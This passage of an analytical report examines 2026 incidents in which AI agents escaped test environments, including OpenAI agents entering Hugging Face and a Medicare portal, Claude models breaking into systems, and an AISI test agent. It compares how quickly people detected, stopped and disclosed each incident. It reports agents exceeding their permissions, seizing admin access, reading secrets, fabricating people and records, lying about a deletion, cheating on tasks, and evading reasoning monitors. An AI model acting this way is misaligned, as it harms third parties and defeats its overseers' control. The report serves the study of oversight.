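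| 3 | Similar incidents in different settings, or several indicators in the same system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has broken down, corrections fail and harm is occurring on a large scale |

The most important step is from Level 3 to Level 4. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) explains that people can still reverse the situation at Level 3 but may be losing that ability at Level 4. The scale is meant to show policymakers when to stop and intervene.

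### From an observation to a decision

Unauthorised acquisition of resources is one of the easier indicators to spot. Monitoring staff can look for unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permissions or attempts to copy data out of a system. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents had no legitimate reason to leave their isolated test environment for the open internet, let alone enter another company's servers. The Institute for Security and Technology therefore treated the break-in as an indication of loss of control.

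The Institute then judged how serious the incident was, considering it alongside break-ins by Anthropic's models and unauthorised actions by AI agents in a UK government test. It rated the incidents Level 2 because they had affected real systems and all matched the same indicator.

That rating looks low by the Institute's own criteria. Two or more indicators in the same system can be a sign of Level 3, and the Institute found two in the Hugging Face case and three in the British one. The criteria also cause problems higher up the scale. In 2025 a coding agent wiped a production database, then invented more than 4,000 user records and falsely said that nobody could undo the deletion. The Institute matches this to three indicators, and the agent had also concealed its actions and done harm. All of these are signs of Level 4, yet people quickly contained the incident. The number of indicators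 is a poor measure of whether a situation is reversible, so responders would do better to ask directly whether they can still restore a safe state, and how long they will be able to do so.

The last step should be a decision, but the Institute does not say what anyone should do at Level 2. Instead, it offers policymakers questions, such as who else was affected, what instructions the agents had received and whether the agents had worked together. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an Oman Observer article by the head of CISA from 2021 to 2025, goes further by proposing a council of experts. The council would ask which plausible explanation of the signals was the most dangerous, and what the government should do if it were true. Each meeting would produce a secret assessment with the evidence on both sides, the main gaps and concrete steps to reduce the risk. This would connect warnings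 to action, but a council that always planned for the worst explanation could recommend many unnecessary measures.

A behaviour is a poor warning of a loss of control if harmless AI systems often show it too. CNAS (2026) cites a METR finding that leading models cheated in at least one in six of their successes on METR's hardest tasks. The Institute would probably count this cheating as goal misgeneralisation. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 2% of AI systems are heading for a loss of control and that 90% of those cheat. If 60% of the harmless systems also cheat, catching a system cheating raises the probability that it is dangerous only from 2% to about 3%. If just 1% of the harmless systems cheated, the probability would rise to about 65%. Cold War analysts had an advantage because they knew what their opponent normally did in peacetime.

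Warnings can also come too late. Anthropic found its models' break-ins only when it reviewed some 141,000 test runs in late July 2026, though the earliest had happened in April. The Institute acknowledges that a loss of control might develop in ways nobody foresaw, that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, and that AI may act faster than people can respond. An indicator therefore helps most when it automatically triggers a precaution that causes little disruption, such as OpenAI's stop for models that reach the internet.

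### What AI companies rehearse

AI companies hold exercises too. Curi (2026) reports in the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately preparing for the aftermath of a catastrophe. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Escaped AI agents or a person misusing a model might cause it.

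The preparations Curi describes are mainly for handling public and political anger. The planners assume Democrats would move quickly to shut down AI, but that the economy's dependence on AI investment and the spread of freely downloadable models would make this difficult. The companies are focusing on educating members of Congress, because they want to influence the laws politicians would turn to after a disaster. Having proposals ready could save time in a crisis, but the proposals would come from the companies the laws were supposed to control.

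Curi describes no rehearsal for stopping an AI system. OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of scenarios, which might include stopping a system, and Anthropic declined to comment. Both companies have shown that they can stop some of their own work. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. But these pauses affected only work on computers the companies controlled.

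In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) criticises such planning for repeating a thirty-year-old script from US cybersecurity policy, in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic and politicians will act only in the aftermath, unless fear of the scenario moves them first. Journalists then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat. This is a reasonable criticism of one part of Curi's report, which says many industry insiders expect a major event within six to 12 months. Their expectation may be well informed, but rehearsing a disaster does not make it more likely. Some of RAND's players also worried about panic, although disaster researchers have generally found that mass panic is rare.

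The criticism applies less to practical drills, which are worthwhile even if the disaster never happens. A drill in which staff actually tried to stop a running model might have revealed the fault in OpenAI's automatic shutdown before the escape of 20 September.

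## The incidents of 2026: how developers and governments responded

The designers of a crisis exercise have to assume how soon anyone notices that an AI system is misbehaving and whether it stops when told to. Real incidents provide evidence on both points. For four incidents in 2026, the public record is detailed enough to compare the responses:

- In June an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.
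- In July OpenAI's models entered the systems of Hugging Face.
- Between July and September Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models during cybersecurity tests.
- In July an agent in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tried to get malicious code into a real software project.

In all four incidents, the agents were working on tasks people had set, and they ran on computers that their developer or tester could switch off. Responders did not need a court order or help from abroad, and they did not have to damage infrastructure. The incidents therefore provide evidence about early containment, but not about recovering from a system that has entrenched itself elsewhere.

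### The responses compared

The table draws on OpenAI's technical report about the Hugging Face break-in, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AISI's *Incident Report*, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and Anthropic's longer assessment from September. For Medicare, the fullest record is the almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them as a timeline.

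| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Claude break-ins | AISI test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 19 June | 11–13 July | One in January, three from April onwards | 25–28 July |
| Who noticed first | OpenAI, in a later review | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in later reviews | AISI's security team |
| Delay before the developer or tester noticed | At most 54 days | 8 days | Six to eight months for the earliest | About 3 days |
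| What people stopped | Not public | The test runs, then all use of the main model | All of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | All the test runs |
| Time from noticing to stopping | Not public | About five and a half hours | Same day | Within an hour |
| What people repaired | The portal (details not public) | Both companies rebuilt systems and replaced credentials | Not public | AISI and GitHub, which hosts the project, removed what the agent had left there |
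| When victims heard from the developer or tester | 10 September, by email | 20 July, when Hugging Face already knew of the break-in | 27 July for two, later for a third; date for the fourth not public | Exact dates not public |
| When authorities heard | The same email, which took nine days to reach the prime minister's office | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | Not public | AISI is part of the government |

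AISI reacted fastest. On the morning of 28 July, its monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They later found 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

But the activity had begun three days before the alert. AISI relied on general security monitoring that was not designed to watch the test as it ran, so a quieter agent might have gone unnoticed for longer. A human maintainer of the software project, rather than the quick shutdown, had stopped the malicious code by refusing it, even though the agent had invented people to argue for it. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

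### Missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had several chances to respond before its agents reached Hugging Face:

- **Around 26 May:** a team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run.
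- **5 July:** after an internal software service crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service and closed the routes they knew about.
- **7 July:** the tests resumed. Just after midnight UTC the next day, agents reached the internet again.

The monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, and people understood what had triggered it but not how serious it was. According to OpenAI, its incident-response leaders did not know in early July that the agents were communicating or why that mattered. OpenAI now requires staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can show that it is a false alarm. This rule would probably have stopped the June run two weeks before the break-in.

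In July the responders repaired the software but kept using the same models. Some of the agents that found new routes around the controls ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier routes were open. The model may have learned that looking for such routes worked, in which case closing them did not fix the main problem.

Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted. OpenAI's timeline is consistent with this.

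OpenAI's decisive alert came at 12.03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the runs at 17.37. In between, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. It would have been better to stop the runs first and investigate afterwards.

The clean-up also supports Gruetzemacher's warning that removal has to be nearly complete. On 19 July agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left, and used them to regain administrator access. On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using the main model and closely related models was shut down, but six days later they found another version still running. Finding every copy on other people's computers would be much harder than on the company's own.

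### How the victim coped

Hugging Face had to expel the agents without knowing whose they were or being able to switch them off. In that respect, its response is the closest of the four to dealing with a rogue AI from the outside. An AI tool that sorts security alerts helped staff spot the intrusion. They closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and told law enforcement, all within about five days of the first break-in.

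Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready beforehand. Releasing a model openly makes it harder to shut down, but it can also give responders a tool that no supplier can withhold during an emergency.

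The success is weaker evidence of how well a response to a determined adversary would work. OpenAI found that its agents were looking for the answers to a test. Agents trying to stay in Hugging Face's systems might have been much harder to remove.

### Searching old records

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It identified three incidents the next day and contacted the affected organisations the following Monday. It could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed anything.

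Anthropic responded quickly once it discovered the incidents, but it was slow to discover them. The first scan missed a fourth incident, from January, because it left out a set of transcripts. Staff found those transcripts in August while preparing material for METR's independent investigation. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others that were similar or worse.

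That result is reassuring, but it depends on an AI model judging the behaviour of closely related models, and Anthropic has shown how this can fail. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software registry, while repeatedly stating in its written reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read this reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the incident because they too accepted the model's reasoning. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen did catch this behaviour reliably.

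PyPI's own security systems removed the package after about an hour, without anyone knowing that an AI model was responsible. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. Safeguards of this kind are valuable because they work even when the model's developer has noticed nothing.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had been told they had no internet access. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. Victims mainly need to know about the intrusion, so a developer can tell them at once and correct its explanation later.

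### How long Australia waited to hear

Of the incidents with public dates, the Medicare case had the slowest notification. The agent, which had been asked to research medical spending, broke into the portal on 19 June. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September.

The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI safety institute nine days after the email was sent.

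The government therefore waited about 92 days in total:

- up to 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach
- at least 29 days before OpenAI reported it
- 9 days before the report reached the people who would lead a national response

Better detection could have shortened only the first of these periods. The other 38 days passed after OpenAI knew, and an agreed contact on each side might have prevented most of that delay. By comparison, OpenAI told Hugging Face about its models' likely involvement on the day it found the evidence. Hugging Face had already gone public by then, which may partly explain the quicker disclosure.

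The delay seems to have done little direct harm. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. But the flaw was still there in September, so other attackers could have used it for almost three months. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face incident. The Australian government had not yet heard that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its own portals five weeks earlier.

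Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the disclosure took far too long (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Three other government systems may also have been compromised (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). The government has since set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and said it plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

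New reporting laws may not cover cases like these. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the kill-switch bill before the US Congress would require reports only of events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". That would exclude the Hugging Face and Claude break-ins, because both happened during tests.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI paused work twice. In August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training with rewards for completing tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The second pause followed the escape of 20 September, when the automatic shutdown failed, and lasted until 1 October. TechSpot reports that this pause covered training and evaluating the most capable models and running them with tools. OpenAI also decided to start a fresh training run rather than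 resume training the model that had escaped. This went further than its response in early July, when it fixed the software and carried on with the same models.

In October OpenAI said that its most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). This removes many opportunities for harm, but only if the isolation holds. The agents that reached Hugging Face were also supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that the company's strongest models now continually test the containment, and describes the 35-second halt system that OpenAI introduced after the September escape.

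OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if the staff it pages do not respond within a short time. It plans to specify in advance who may pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart. This might have helped on 27 June, when the decision fell to whoever was on call.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier for its internal cybersecurity tests. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to cut off internet access by default, check that it is cut off before every test and monitor runs in real time. AISI is adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls too.

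These measures mostly address the failures that people have already seen. There is little public evidence yet of how well they work.

### Whether detection lags behind

Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, that laboratories moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control, which is necessary for containing it, has not kept pace with what AI can do.

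The Hugging Face timeline supports this. Agents regained internet access about 276 hours before the alert of 19 July, and staff took another five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. A 35-second halt immediately after the alert would have cut the agents' access from about 281.5 hours to about 276, a reduction of only 2%. The last few hours still mattered because the agents read OpenAI's secrets then.

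In the AISI case too, detection took days but stopping the runs took less than an hour. The escape of 20 September is a counterexample, because monitoring caught it quickly but the run then continued for hours. Slow detection also doesn't explain why staff let the June run continue, or why Australia waited a month after OpenAI had recorded the breach. Verma's argument fits most of these delays, but developers also need to improve how they interpret warnings and pass them on.

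### How serious the incidents were

All four incidents appear to fall under "deviation", the lowest of Stix and colleagues' grades. Their full costs are not public, but nothing suggests they came near the grade's upper limit of about $1.4 billion. The responses would all fall within Gruetzemacher's Class 0, since people isolated and rebuilt particular systems without restricting wider infrastructure. None of the four meets the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s definition of loss of control, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly.

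Gardels takes a darker view of the Hugging Face case in *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, drawing on a conversation with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell describes a threshold beyond which an AI system will achieve its objectives whatever people want. The Hugging Face agents had not crossed it, since OpenAI could still stop them. Russell also describes an earlier threshold, when the time left before losing control becomes shorter than the time needed to learn how to keep it. Most of the people he talks to think we have already passed that one. We cannot tell from a single break-in whether they are right, because that depends on how fast AI and safety research will advance.

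The outcome was mild partly because of what the agents were trying to do. In 276 hours, a connection of a billion bits a second could send about 124 copies of a one-terabyte model. There is no sign that the agents tried this, and they would first have needed access to their own weights. But if an agent could copy itself, a similar delay might let it spread beyond the reach of a Class 0 response.

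### What the disclosed cases leave out

These figures come only from incidents that someone noticed and made public. The table omits incidents that nobody has found, so typical detection delays are probably longer than it suggests. The agents best at hiding are the least likely to appear in it. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, which may be one reason it could find them.

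The disclosures were also linked. Hugging Face's investigation helped OpenAI recognise its models' role, and OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed, and Services Australia seems to have learned of its breach from OpenAI's email. If Hugging Face had also missed its intrusion, the public might know about far fewer incidents.

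Outsiders may also report incidents that a developer has not confirmed. According to TechSpot, the research organisation Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this, and the department found no evidence that its systems were affected.

Another bias is that the incidents show more alarming behaviour than ordinary use would. Most happened in hacking tests with some safeguards switched off, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. OpenAI and Anthropic say the safeguards on their released products would have detected or blocked the behaviour. The Medicare case is harder to discount because, although that agent also lacked the usual safeguards, its task was to research medical spending, which gave it no reason to attack anything.

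The main accounts also come from organisations that have reputations to protect, and the companies may face lawsuits. OpenAI and Anthropic have both brought in METR to examine what happened, which should make it harder to leave out damaging details. Much of the public timeline of the Medicare incident comes from documents the government released at the request of a senator, Fatima Payman. Without that request, the public might not know how long the warning took to move through the government.
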